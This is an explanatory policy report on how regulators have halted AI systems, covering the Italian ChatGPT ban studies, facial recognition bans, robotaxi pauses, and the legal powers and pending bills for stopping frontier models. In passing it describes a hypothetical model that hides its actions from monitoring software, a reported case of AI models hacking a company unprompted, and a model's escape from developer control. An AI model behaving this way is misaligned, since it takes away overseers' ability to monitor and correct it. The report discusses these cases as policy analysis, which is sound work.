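Some halts, including Amazon's and Microsoft's voluntary ones on police use of facial recognition, have no end condition that the company could meet by its own efforts. This matters more when a regulator orders the halt, because the company cannot lift it whenever it likes, as it can with a voluntary one.

An open-ended prohibition can make sense if the objection is to the use itself, as it partly was in San Francisco. The Garante objected mostly to things DeepSeek could change, and an order without a lifting condition gives the company less incentive to change them. Such an order also fits poorly with the European Commission's tests on missing evidence and review.

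DeepSeek's behaviour in its two Italian cases suggests that the incentive to cooperate matters. It told the Garante that EU law did not apply, but in the later competition case it hired lawyers, attended a hearing and revised its proposals twice over months of negotiation. The competition authority could fine it up to €10 million, and offered to close the case without finding an infringement if the commitments were good enough. DeepSeek may have cooperated for other reasons too. Warnings in Italian cost it far less than moving its users' data out of China would have, and the earlier ban may have taught the company to take Italian regulators more seriously.

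## Measured costs and benefits of stopping an AI system

Regulators have mostly imposed and lifted restrictions on AI without measuring their costs or benefits. Researchers have since measured some of the costs, and they have learned most from Italy's block on ChatGPT, a natural experiment that began without warning, applied to one country and ended after four weeks. The evidence on facial recognition and driverless cars is less direct, and the benefits of any restriction are harder to measure than its costs.

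### How the Italian studies work

If Italian programmers produced less in the first week of April 2023 than in the last week of March, the ban might be the reason, but so might the approach of Easter. Economists separate the two by comparing the change in Italy with the change in a similar country that kept ChatGPT, a method they call difference-in-differences. Here is an example with invented numbers for the weekly output of a group of programmers:

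| | Week before the ban | First week of the ban | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | 50 | 44 | −6 |
| France | 40 | 38 | −2 |
| Estimated effect of the ban | | | −4 |

Italian output fell by 6, but French output fell by 2 without any ban, so the method attributes only the remaining 4 to the ban. This is right only if Italian output would also have fallen by 2 had ChatGPT stayed online. Nobody can observe that, so researchers usually check whether the two countries' output moved together in earlier weeks.

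### Software developers

Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) published the first estimate, in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, while the ban was still in force. They followed more than 8,000 people in Italy, Austria and France who used GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They reported that Italian developers' output fell by around 50 percent in the first two business days and then recovered.

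That figure covers only releases (finished versions of a program that others can download) by users who listed a company or other organisation on their profiles. About 2.4 percent of these users published a release on a given day, and the ban cut that by 1.2 percentage points. The estimate is imprecise, compatible with a fall of anywhere from about 10 to 90 percent. Three broader measures of activity did not change significantly, and users without a listed affiliation showed no significant change at all.

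A year later, Kreitmeir and Raschky replaced this paper with *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), a study of 36,000 users that added Spain to the comparison. They found no significant effect on overall output during the first four working days of the ban. Less experienced users, whose accounts dated from 2017 or later, became about 8 percent more likely to produce something on a given day, and project owners accepted more of their proposed changes. Experienced users closed fewer issues, which are reports of bugs and other tasks, though this result is only weakly significant. The 50 percent figure is therefore a poor estimate of the ban's effect on Italian programmers' output.

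Kreitmeir and Raschky suspect that ChatGPT had been giving novices code with errors they struggled to find and fix. They cite a test in which ChatGPT answered 52 percent of programming questions incorrectly. They also acknowledge that ChatGPT may simply have been a distraction.

Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Code*, found the opposite for novices. They used data on 88,022 GitHub users to compare Italy with France and Portugal over 16 weeks, from eight weeks before the ban to four weeks after it. Productivity, measured by counting new projects, code updates and proposed changes, fell by 6.4 percent during the ban. It fell by 15.2 percent among the quarter of users with the newest accounts, while more experienced users showed no significant change.

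The longer period is an advantage, but the results are less reliable than the sample size suggests. The weekly estimates show a drop in Italian output of about 8 percent in the first week of the ban and 7 percent in the fourth, with no significant change in between. Seven and eight weeks before the ban, Italian output was 6 to 7 percent higher, relative to the other countries, than it was just before the ban. Those differences were not statistically significant, but they are as large as the effect the study reports. Bonabi and colleagues also credit ChatGPT with a 9.6 percent increase in knowledge sharing, such as reviewing other people's code, but that increase came after the ban ended. If developers depended on ChatGPT for knowledge sharing, it should have fallen during the ban, and it did not fall significantly.

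The results for novices may differ partly because of timing. Kreitmeir and Raschky found that novices' gains shrank after two days, so a brief improvement could have given way to a longer decline. The two teams also defined novices differently, and both estimated experience from the age of a GitHub account, although a veteran programmer can open a new one. Together, the studies suggest that the ban reduced developers' output by a few percent at most, but it remains unclear whether it helped or hurt novices.

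### Getting around the block

Some Italians kept using ChatGPT during the ban. In their first paper, Kreitmeir and Raschky compared Italy with a weighted combination of other EU countries that had followed similar trends. On the first working day of the ban, Italian searches for VPNs rose by 52 percentage points on Google's scale, which measures searches relative to their peak. The increase faded over the next three days. Use of Tor bridges, unlisted entry points to a network that hides users' locations, rose by about 9 percent over the week.

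A search for a VPN does not prove that someone installed one, and many employers prohibit VPNs on work devices. But these studies count any Italian who reached ChatGPT through a VPN as having lost access, so they probably understate the harm of losing ChatGPT. They could still be accurate about the harm of the ban itself, since an actual ban comes with workarounds.

Bonabi and colleagues tried to rule out this problem by looking only at the first week, when they thought few people would have set up a VPN, but the search data suggest that interest in VPNs was highest that week. Their check on GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that stayed available in Italy, is more convincing. Output fell by a similar amount in programming languages that Copilot fully supported and in those it did not, so developers do not seem to have switched to it in large numbers.

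### Investors and analysts

The largest estimated cost is in stock returns. In *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*, Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues (2023) paired 228 Italian companies with 228 companies of similar size, profitability and industry from the UK and the rest of the EU. During the ban, Italian companies in the industries most exposed to generative AI, such as information and professional services, underperformed by about 9 percent. Newer and smaller companies also did worse than older and larger ones. The Italian market as a whole did not move significantly.

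Losing ChatGPT for four weeks cannot plausibly explain a 9 percent fall in a company's value. A company worth 15 times its annual profit would lose only about half a percent of its value if it earned nothing for four weeks. Investors must have been reacting to something else, perhaps the fear of further restrictions. The exposed companies' share prices did not noticeably recover in the two months after ChatGPT returned, which fits that explanation. If so, the 9 percent reflects the cost of an unpredictable regulator more than the cost of losing the tool, and a clearer order with published conditions might have avoided some of the loss.

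The evidence on financial analysts is better because the researchers could compare analysts in Italy with analysts abroad who covered the same Italian company. Both groups had the same company news, but only the analysts in Italy lost access to ChatGPT. The sample was 177 analysts, about a third of them in Italy, who covered 112 companies. Those in Italy became about 11 percent less likely to issue a forecast in a given month.

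In the journal version, *The impact of generative AI on information processing* (2025), Bertomeu and colleagues used software that detects AI-written text and found that Italian analysts used AI less during the ban. The effects were larger among analysts whose earlier reports looked more like AI writing, which makes coincidence a less likely explanation. Forecasts also became less accurate. The gap between buying and selling prices for Italian shares widened, a sign that traders were less sure what the shares were worth.

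### What a four-week block can show

We can't infer the cost of a permanent ban from any of these studies. During a four-week ban, a programmer can put off a task until ChatGPT returns, and a company has little time to buy a different tool or move work abroad. A longer ban would give people time to find substitutes, which would lower the cost, but it could also discourage investment and slow learning. Bonabi and colleagues found that Italian developers took up 8.4 percent fewer new programming languages during the ban. Such a loss could accumulate over years, though the result is only weakly significant.

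ChatGPT was also only four months old when the Garante acted. People who have organised their work around AI for several years would have more to lose from a sudden block, and the models they would lose are far better at programming than the one Italians lost in 2023. The Italian estimates are most useful for judging short suspensions of a new service that has partial substitutes, and provide little evidence about the effects of restricting a whole class of models.

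### Facial recognition and crime

Most research on facial recognition and crime examines what happened when police adopted the software. *Police facial recognition applications and violent crime control in U.S. cities* (2025) covers 268 cities between 1997 and 2020 and uses differences in when their police adopted it. Adoption was followed by lower rates of felony violence and homicide, without greater racial disparities in arrests for violent offences. Cities that adopted earlier saw larger reductions.

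Johnson, Johnson and McCurdy (2022) reached a different conclusion about race. Across 1,136 cities in 2016, they found that police use of facial recognition was associated with a wider racial disparity in arrests, with higher rates for Black people and lower rates for white people. Because they compared cities in a single year, they are less able to rule out that cities with the software already had wider disparities. The two studies also looked at different arrests, since the first study's result on race concerns only violent offences.

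The first study's result does not show that a ban raises the murder rate. Police choose when to adopt facial recognition, often as part of a wider investment in cameras and analysis that might reduce crime by itself, and a ban on facial recognition leaves the rest of that investment in place. Several cities also banned software that their police did not have or barely used, so those bans could remove little benefit. Some police departments that had used the software continued to do so through other agencies. The study's data also end in 2020, only a year after the first ban.

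*Facing the Facts* (Taliaferro, 2025), an undergraduate thesis at the University of Virginia, measures the effect of bans directly by comparing eight Massachusetts cities that banned facial recognition between 2019 and 2021 with the rest of a sample of 293 cities and towns. Records obtained by the ACLU show that officers in at least four of the eight, including Boston, had requested face searches before the bans, so the bans in those cities could have had an effect.

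Taliaferro found no significant effect on violent crime, but this is weak reassurance because the estimates are imprecise. For aggravated assault, the data are compatible with anything from a fall of about a third to a rise of about a fifth, relative to the sample average. Property damage rose by about four incidents per 100,000 people a month, but this is significant only at the 10 percent level. The thesis tests 12 categories of crime, so we would expect about one to look significant at that level by chance.

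Other evidence is weaker still. In a student thesis on Chicago, Gao found that police use of facial recognition was associated with less motor vehicle theft but had no correlation with violent crime. London's police said the technology contributed to the city's record-low murder rate in 2025, according to Biometric Update's *London police says facial recognition contributed to murder rate drop*, but they also credited better detective work and action against organised crime. The citywide murder rate alone cannot show how much each of these contributed.

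### Ten million miles without driverless cars

We can use published crash rates to estimate how pausing driverless cars would affect the number of injury crashes. Waymo reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. They were in 0.67 crashes with a reported injury per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. Both figures count crashes regardless of fault.

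Suppose a regulator stops Waymo's cars for ten million miles and people drive those miles instead. The human drivers would be in 10 × 3.77 = 37.7 injury crashes, and Waymo's cars would have been in 10 × 0.67 = 6.7. The pause would therefore bring about 31 extra injury crashes. About two of them would involve a serious injury or a death. The result depends heavily on the city:

| Area | Waymo, injury crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Extra injury crashes from a ten-million-mile pause |
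|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | 0.67 | 6.71 | 60 |
| Atlanta | 0.81 | 6.44 | 56 |
| Austin | 0.52 | 3.25 | 27 |
| Los Angeles | 0.86 | 2.49 | 16 |
| Phoenix | 0.56 | 1.95 | 14 |
| All areas | 0.67 | 3.77 | 31 |

The calculation assumes that people would drive every mile the robotaxis would have driven. Some passengers would instead walk, take a bus or stay at home, and robotaxis drive empty miles between passengers that people using their own cars would not. If people drove only 70 percent of the distance, the pause would lead to about 20 extra injury crashes. The calculation also assumes that the replacement drivers would be as dangerous as average, but the average includes drunk and distracted drivers, and a professional taxi driver might be safer.

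Waymo also raises the human benchmark to account for the estimated 32 percent of injury crashes that are not reported to police. Using only reported crashes would cut the estimate from 31 to about 19, or to about 11 if people also drove only 70 percent of the miles. These lower figures are probably too low because they leave out real injuries. Waymo's advantage remains large under any of these assumptions.

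Waymo has an obvious interest in the comparison, but outsiders can check much of it. The company must report its crashes to the federal government, and it publishes the data behind its figures. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), an earlier peer-reviewed paper, used the same method over 56.7 million miles. It matched the human data to the vehicle types, road types and locations of Waymo's driving. The estimate for serious injuries is less certain than the one for all injuries, because it rests on only about three serious crashes involving Waymo's cars.

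These numbers are not a sound basis for judging California's freeway order against Waymo, because the benchmark excludes freeways, where speeds are higher and crashes are different. The order also left Waymo free to carry the same passengers on surface streets, so those passengers would not necessarily switch to human drivers. A longer Waymo trip on city streets might be more or less dangerous than a Waymo trip on the freeway.

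A good average also doesn't show that the current software is safe. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that Waymo's software and vehicles keep changing, so the technology may differ from what drove many of the recorded miles. A regulator usually orders a pause because it suspects a new or newly discovered fault. On Waymo's figures, though, the fault would have to raise its cars' injury crash rate more than fivefold before human drivers became safer on city streets. A fault that bad is possible, but a regulator should have evidence of it before stopping a whole fleet on grounds of injuries alone.

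By the same reasoning, the Cruise suspension would have injured more people than it protected if Cruise's cars had otherwise been as safe as Waymo's are now, because human drivers would have replaced them. By Cruise's own estimate, a ten-million-mile pause would prevent at most about one collision like the one in October 2023. But nobody has shown that Cruise's cars were that safe, and the Department of Motor Vehicles had good reason to distrust the company's figures. The calculation also leaves out deterrence. If losing a permit leads other companies to report crashes honestly, the suspension may prevent injuries in their fleets for years.

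### Evidence of benefits

Researchers can rarely observe the harm a restriction prevents, so they have to infer its benefit from the changes it produced. For ChatGPT in Italy, the main changes were the notices, the age gate and the objection form for non-users. To know how much good these did, we would need to know how many people used the form, how many children the gate turned away and what would have happened to them otherwise. None of the studies of the Italian ban measured this.

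*Theorizing the regulation of generative AI*, an academic critique, argues that the ban was flawed because regulators failed to recognise what is distinctive about generative AI. This objection is fair when applied to the demand that OpenAI correct false statements about people, since the company had no reliable way to do so. It is less persuasive when applied to the notices and the age gate, which any website could provide.

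Detroit offers slightly better evidence, because police behaviour changed there as well as the written rules. Facial recognition had led to three misidentifications and lawsuits. BridgeDetroit reported that, under a 2024 settlement with one of the victims, police may no longer arrest someone solely because of a face match, or put someone in a line-up because of a match without independent evidence. Biometric Update's *Tighter policies lead to fewer facial recognition searches for Detroit police* reported that police ran nine searches in 2025, 91 percent fewer than in 2023. The department attributes the drop to the new policies.

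Fewer searches mean fewer chances to arrest the wrong person, so the settlement probably prevented some harm. But only three wrongful arrests are known since 2017, so a year without another would prove little. The roughly 90 searches that police no longer ran might also have identified some guilty people. The settlement restricted searches without banning them, and three of the nine that remained concerned murders. This suggests that strict conditions can remove most of a technology's use while keeping it for serious crimes.

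The published record is biased against restriction because the benefits of a ban are hard to observe. When the Garante cut off ChatGPT, it affected programmers whose activity was timestamped on GitHub and companies whose share prices were public. No similar data exist for children who did not receive an unsuitable answer or people whose details a chatbot did not reveal. Researchers study what they have data on, so adding up the published findings on the Italian ban would show several costs and almost no benefits, whether or not the ban was worthwhile.

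The bias is worst for rare, severe harms. A restriction that removed a 1 percent annual chance of a disaster would appear to have achieved nothing in 99 years out of 100, while its costs would recur every year.

Officials also respond to visible harms. Shortly before New Orleans repealed its ban on facial recognition in 2022, Reuters reported that homicides there had risen 67 percent over two years. Some of that rise came before the ban, which was then only about a year and a half old, and crime was also rising in cities without one. The figure therefore could not show that the ban had caused deaths, but the murders were visible to residents, unlike any wrongful arrests the ban had prevented.

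Some costs of restriction are just as hard to see, and leaving them out biases the record the other way. If a pause in driverless taxis leads to 31 extra injury crashes, they will look like ordinary crashes, and the victims will not know that a robotaxi might have prevented them. The effects of delayed launches are also hard to measure. Europeans who waited a month for Google's Bard had not worked with it before, so an economist could not look for a drop in their output after losing access, as the Italian studies did. A count of late products shows how often Europeans waited, but not what they would have done with the products.

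The direction of the bias therefore depends partly on the kind of restriction. Suspending a popular service angers users and produces usable data within days, so its costs are likely to be better documented than its benefits. A launch delay produces less evidence of either, and a regulator can more easily mistake a lack of complaints for a lack of harm.

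## Legal powers to stop AI systems, and what is missing for frontier development

Most authorities that have stopped an AI system used a power meant for something else. Italy's Garante regulates personal data, California's DMV regulates cars, and San Francisco's supervisors control what their own departments buy. Each could act because the system involved something it already governed. A frontier model in training may involve none of these, and as of December 2026, neither the United States nor the European Union has a law that clearly lets a government stop its training.

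### Five features of the powers

| Power | What it attaches to | Trigger | Speed | Burden of proof | Judicial review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| City ban | A city's own purchases and use | The council's judgment | Already in force; lawsuits take years | The person who sues | After notice and a 30-day wait |
| Urgent GDPR order | Personal data | Suspected breach | Same day | The company | After the order |
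| Irish High Court action | Personal data | Urgent need to protect people's rights | One day in X's case | The regulator | Before the order |
| California permit | Driverless cars on public roads | Unreasonable risk or imminent hazard | Same day if the hazard is imminent | The company | After a hearing inside the DMV |
| US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) order | Business practices | Likely substantial injury to consumers | Years in Rite Aid's case | The FTC | A court approves the order |
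| EU AI Act prohibition | Listed uses of AI | The use itself | Already in force; fines need an investigation | The authority | After the decision |
| US export control | Foreigners' access to technology | National security | Same day | The company, which needs a licence | Very limited |

The fastest powers mostly put the burden of proof on the company and leave judicial review until later. The exception is the Irish case, where the regulator had to persuade a judge first but still got a result within a day because X gave way. Court review before an order takes effect can therefore be quick, at least when the regulator's case is strong.

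### The Rite Aid order

In December 2023 the FTC, which enforces American consumer protection law, barred the pharmacy chain Rite Aid for five years from using facial recognition for security or surveillance. According to the FTC's complaint, Rite Aid had used the software in hundreds of stores between 2012 and 2020 to spot suspected shoplifters, without checking how accurate it was. Employees acting on false matches followed customers, publicly accused them or searched them, and one of those searched was an 11-year-old girl.

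The FTC relied on its power over unfair practices. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury, consumers cannot reasonably avoid the injury, and the benefits do not outweigh it. The words "likely to cause" allow the FTC to act before injury occurs, and the last condition requires it to weigh benefits against harm, which the Garante did not do in its order against ChatGPT. But the FTC used the power late. Rite Aid said it had stopped using the software more than three years earlier. The company settled without accepting the allegations, so no court tested them. It closed its last stores in 2025, less than two years into the ban.

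The order also required Rite Aid to delete the photographs it had collected and any algorithms developed from them. The Garante never asked OpenAI to do anything comparable. The Rite Aid order is a precedent in American law for making a company destroy a model, but it was based on the company's misuse of data, and a company can build a dangerous model without misusing data.

### The EU's prohibited practices

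The EU's AI Act bans certain uses of AI. The original list of eight, in force since 2 February 2025, includes social scoring, manipulation that causes significant harm, emotion recognition at work and in schools, and building face databases by indiscriminately scraping images from the internet or security cameras. Police may use live facial recognition in public places only for a few purposes, such as finding a kidnapping victim or preventing a terrorist attack. A company that breaks one of these rules risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7 percent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

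These eight prohibitions are bans in the strict sense, like San Francisco's, but they also apply to private companies and cover the whole EU. They concern what people do with AI rather than what a model is capable of. A model's ability to help someone make a biological weapon would not by itself bring it under any of them.

### A dangerous model that nobody has released

Suppose a laboratory in California is a few weeks from finishing a new model. Its own tests suggest that the model could help a novice make a biological weapon and that it sometimes hides its actions from monitoring software. Only employees can use the model, and the laboratory has not decided whether to release it.

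Most of the powers in the table do not apply to developing a frontier model. A city's refusal to buy has no effect on a model that is not for sale. The DMV can withdraw permits only for autonomous vehicles. The EU's list of prohibited practices does not include training a dangerous model.

The FTC has a slightly better chance. It can ask a court for an injunction if it has reason to believe that a company is about to break the law, and it could argue that reckless training is likely to injure consumers. But its AI cases have concerned products, advertising and data. In the Rite Aid case, for example, the company had already used facial recognition on shoppers. To stop a training run, the FTC would have to persuade a judge that training a model with no customers is an unfair practice toward consumers.

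Data protection law comes closest to a power to stop frontier development, because Ireland's regulator has already used it to stop training at Meta and X. But it applies only when training uses personal data. Most text collected from the web contains some. Later training, in which a model practises on code, mathematics or simulated tasks, uses much less, and the model may acquire some of its most dangerous skills at this stage.

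A data protection order would also address privacy rather than the danger the model poses. If the regulator made the laboratory remove every name from the virology papers in its training data, the model would be no safer. A ban on using any personal data might stop the training altogether, but the regulator would then be using privacy law as a pretext, and a court could well find the order disproportionate. The GDPR might not apply at all, because it covers a company outside the EU only if the company offers goods or services to people there or monitors their behaviour.

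Any authority would also have to know that the model exists, and the GDPR does not require the laboratory to report that its model can help make weapons.

### The EU's power over general-purpose models

Article 93 of the AI Act gives the EU its strongest power over frontier models. It lets the European Commission ask the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict its availability, withdraw it or recall it. Such a request is close to an order, because a provider that refuses can be fined up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can first demand documents and evaluate the model. It may also open a "structured dialogue", in which a company can offer commitments that the Commission then makes binding.

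The Commission needs a "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk before it can require a company to reduce that risk. The clause on withdrawal and recall is looser, containing only the general requirement that the measure be necessary and appropriate. A company can challenge a decision in the EU's courts.

The Commission has been able to use this power only since 2 August 2026, a year after the duties for general-purpose models took effect. Models already on the market when those duties began have until August 2027 to comply. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. Such questioning falls far short of a recall, but the informal delays of Bard and Meta's training began in much the same way.

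Article 93 probably does not cover unreleased models. Restriction, withdrawal and recall all presuppose that the model is on the market, and the Act excludes research, testing and development before that point. Other parts of the Act do cover earlier stages. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold for systemic risk, normally 10^25 calculations in training, so the notice can arrive before training ends. Developers must also assess risks that stem from a model's development.

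If the laboratory plans to sell the model in Europe, the Commission may therefore learn of it early and can threaten to keep it off the market. This threat is strong against a company with many European customers, but weak if the laboratory plans to use the model only internally, for example for its own research.

### Disclosure laws in California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It applies to developers that train models with more than 10^26 calculations, and its strictest requirements apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, which the law defines as risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. They must report critical safety incidents to the state's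 Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger. They must also regularly send the office a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally.

Under the last requirement, California might learn of the dangerous model before its release, but the Office of Emergency Services could not order the laboratory to stop. The state's best option would be to penalize the laboratory for breaking its own published framework, which SB 53 prohibits large developers from doing. If the laboratory had promised to halt training when a model showed these abilities and then continued, the attorney general could seek a penalty of up to $1 million. That is small for such a company, and the laboratory can revise its framework as long as it publishes the change and its reasons.

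New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. The version that the state legislature passed in 2025 would have prohibited developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed this prohibition and brought the law closer to California's. The remaining requirements are mostly about disclosure, including a 72-hour deadline for reporting safety incidents. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus among state and European rules on implementing and publishing safety frameworks. That consensus formed partly because New York dropped its prohibition on releasing unreasonably risky models.

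California may go further. On 18 November 2026, the governor's office published recommendations that include baseline standards set by the state. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* groups these recommendations with two proposals in Congress that would also allow emergency shutdowns. None of the three has become law.

A threshold based on computing power may not last. Carnegie Endowment (2025) warned that rules triggered by a model's characteristics can quickly go out of date, and proposed instead regulating the large companies that develop the most powerful models, as the United States does with banks and insurers. This approach would suit the unreleased model well, because an AI supervisor with powers like a bank supervisor's could examine a laboratory's training before any product existed, just as a bank supervisor can examine lending before any loan goes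 bad. SB 53's revenue threshold is a small step in this direction, but the law covers only companies that also pass its computing threshold.

### Export controls and emergency powers

The US government has already forced a frontier model offline without an AI-specific law. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department directed Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to its newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) reports that another company had apparently warned the department that foreign adversaries could bypass the models' restrictions on finding software vulnerabilities. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented.

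Under export law, showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as an export to that person's country. The directive therefore covered foreigners in California and abroad, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026) reported that Anthropic concluded it could comply only by disabling both models for every customer. Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reported that the department withdrew the restriction on 30 June, after 18 days, in a letter stating that a licence was "no longer required" to export the models.

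This was as fast as any action by the Garante or the DMV, and it was subject to less outside review. Congress has exempted most export-control decisions from the law companies normally use to challenge federal agencies in court, though a company can still bring a constitutional claim.

Export control is also the only existing American power that might affect the model during training, because it can apply to a laboratory's employees. If the Commerce Department placed the unreleased model under export controls, the laboratory would have to keep its foreign researchers away from it, which could badly disrupt the work. But export law restricts who may see a technology and was not written to prevent Americans from making something dangerous at home. American researchers could therefore finish the training, and the model would be just as able to hide its actions from them.

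Emergency powers have similar limits. In October 2023, President Joe Biden used the Defense Production Act to order developers of the largest models to report on their training and safety tests. The White House's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* records that the order went to Congress as a further step in an existing national emergency over cyberattacks. The order gave no agency the power to stop training, and President Donald Trump revoked it in January 2025. Congress wrote the Defense Production Act mainly to make companies produce what the country needs, so a president who used it to stop production would face an obvious legal challenge.

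Trump's order of 2 June 2026 asks developers to submit their most powerful models for government testing up to 30 days before release (Michigan Public, *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models*, 2026). An earlier draft allowed 90 days. Because the process is voluntary, a developer could apparently release a model even if the testers objected, though the Brennan Center pointed out that the developer would risk legal and financial retaliation. Practice has since become stricter than the order's text. In December, *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) described a bill that would require approval before release as, in effect, a formal version of the administration's current approach.

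### China's rules

China has required more before a launch than the United States or Europe, but its main rules also don't cover systems that developers keep in-house. Its interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. A provider whose service could influence public opinion must undergo a security assessment and register its algorithm with the authorities. This process works much like a permit system and focuses heavily on controlling political content.

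China's 2023 measures exclude companies and research institutions that develop generative AI without offering it to the public. On paper, the dangerous model would therefore escape the rules in China, as it would in California. The written rules probably understate the government's power, since Chinese officials can put pressure on a company without citing a specific rule. But a foreign government could not rely on the measures to tell whether China would stop such a model.

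### The bills before Congress

Three American bills, which Hashim and colleagues compared in early December 2026, would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones. The FRONTIER Act began in July as a bipartisan bill on transparency, audits and incident reports, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Representative Lori Trahan's revised version adds the power to block models but sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would create a permit system for releasing advanced models.

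The SAFE AI Act would go furthest. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before internal use and before release. Models would have to meet government standards. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, could limit how fast capabilities grow or limit the "inputs to the development of frontier models", such as computing power. It could also require human oversight of development work, which Hashim and colleagues think would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research.

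Several other proposals are narrower. One, a bipartisan bill from July, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems* reported that the bill's sponsors cited an incident in which OpenAI's models hacked the AI company Hugging Face without being told to.

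Anthropic circulated its own draft bill in October. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), it would let the government block a model's release or use only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to ask a judge for the order, according to Neely's *Anthropic drafted an AI safety bill with court-enforced release blocks* (2026).

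| Proposal | Could the government stop a release? | Could it stop or limit training? |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Yes | No comparable power |
| MONITOR Act | Yes, by refusing approval | No comparable power |
| SAFE AI Act | Yes | Yes, through limits on growth, inputs and automation |
| Homeland Security "kill switch" bill | It could shut down a model in an emergency | Unclear |
| Anthropic's October draft | Yes, through a judge, if the risk is imminent | No |
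| Amodei's November outline | Yes | Yes |

The FRONTIER and MONITOR Acts could keep the hypothetical model from the public, but under either one the laboratory could still finish training it and use it for internal research. One of the two dangers in the example, a model that evades monitoring, does not depend on a release. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation and its allies made the same point in a September letter to Senate leaders, asking that models be examined before companies deploy them "both internally and externally" (ARI, 2026).

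Under the SAFE AI Act, an evaluator inside the laboratory would probably see the alarming test results, and CAISI could limit further training. The bill's sponsors also promise "targeted emergency authority" to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The Commerce Secretary would get this authority almost at once, but most of the bill, including the limits on training, would not apply for 18 months. Until then, the government could halt a model but would lack the evaluators and standards meant to help it decide when to do so.

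None of the three bills would override stronger state laws. Another federal draft from earlier in the year, the Great American AI Act, included a three-year block on state laws about model development, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The three bills' prospects are uncertain. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January (Parekh 2026, *Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027*), but the bills have only one Republican backer, who supports the SAFE AI Act.

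### Amodei's outline

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has changed his position quickly. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported that in June he called for mandatory testing and a government power to block dangerous models. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published with that call, covered the power to "block or deter the deployment" of a model. Stanciuc's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reported that the company promised to revise its October draft of the bill after critics attacked it.

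*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) proposes controls that extend beyond deployment. It outlines five: risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators embedded in the laboratories, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and government control over the pace of the frontier. The government could block risky training, and a laboratory would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

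In the hypothetical laboratory's case, the wait could be the most useful part. Every large jump in ability would trigger the same delay, so the government would not have to prove that the model was dangerous, and embedded evaluators could use the time to look for the hidden behaviour. Under the precautionary principle, this is a modest burden placed on the developer before anyone has evidence of harm. However, someone has to define "much stronger", and a laboratory in a hurry would have a reason to keep each improvement just below that threshold.

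Amodei still opposes a general pause, which he considers infeasible and undesirable. His proposal is also only an outline, whereas the SAFE AI Act has draft text that lawyers can criticise clause by clause.

### Objections

David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, dismissed Amodei's plan as "regulatory capture", in which an industry comes to control the rules meant to restrain it, Axios reported in December 2026. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) raises a related objection from a different political direction. Karpf accepts that competition makes AI more dangerous, but notes that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow and is preparing to sell shares to the public.

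The October draft lends some support to this objection. Hashim (2026) argued in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the draft might make a dangerous release legally harder to prevent than it is now. That is plausible, since the Commerce Department stopped Fable 5 by letter in June. Under the draft, it would have had to convince a judge that a disaster was imminent. The draft also let laboratories pay their own evaluators, provided the payment did not depend on the results.

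But the concern about regulatory capture applies to some proposals more than others, because it depends on who writes the rules. Members of Congress wrote the SAFE AI Act, which is much stricter than Anthropic's draft. A compulsory wait between generations of models would also bind the leading laboratory first, because it reaches each new level before the others. The risk of capture is greater in the details, such as who pays the evaluators and who decides that a model is capable enough to trigger the wait.

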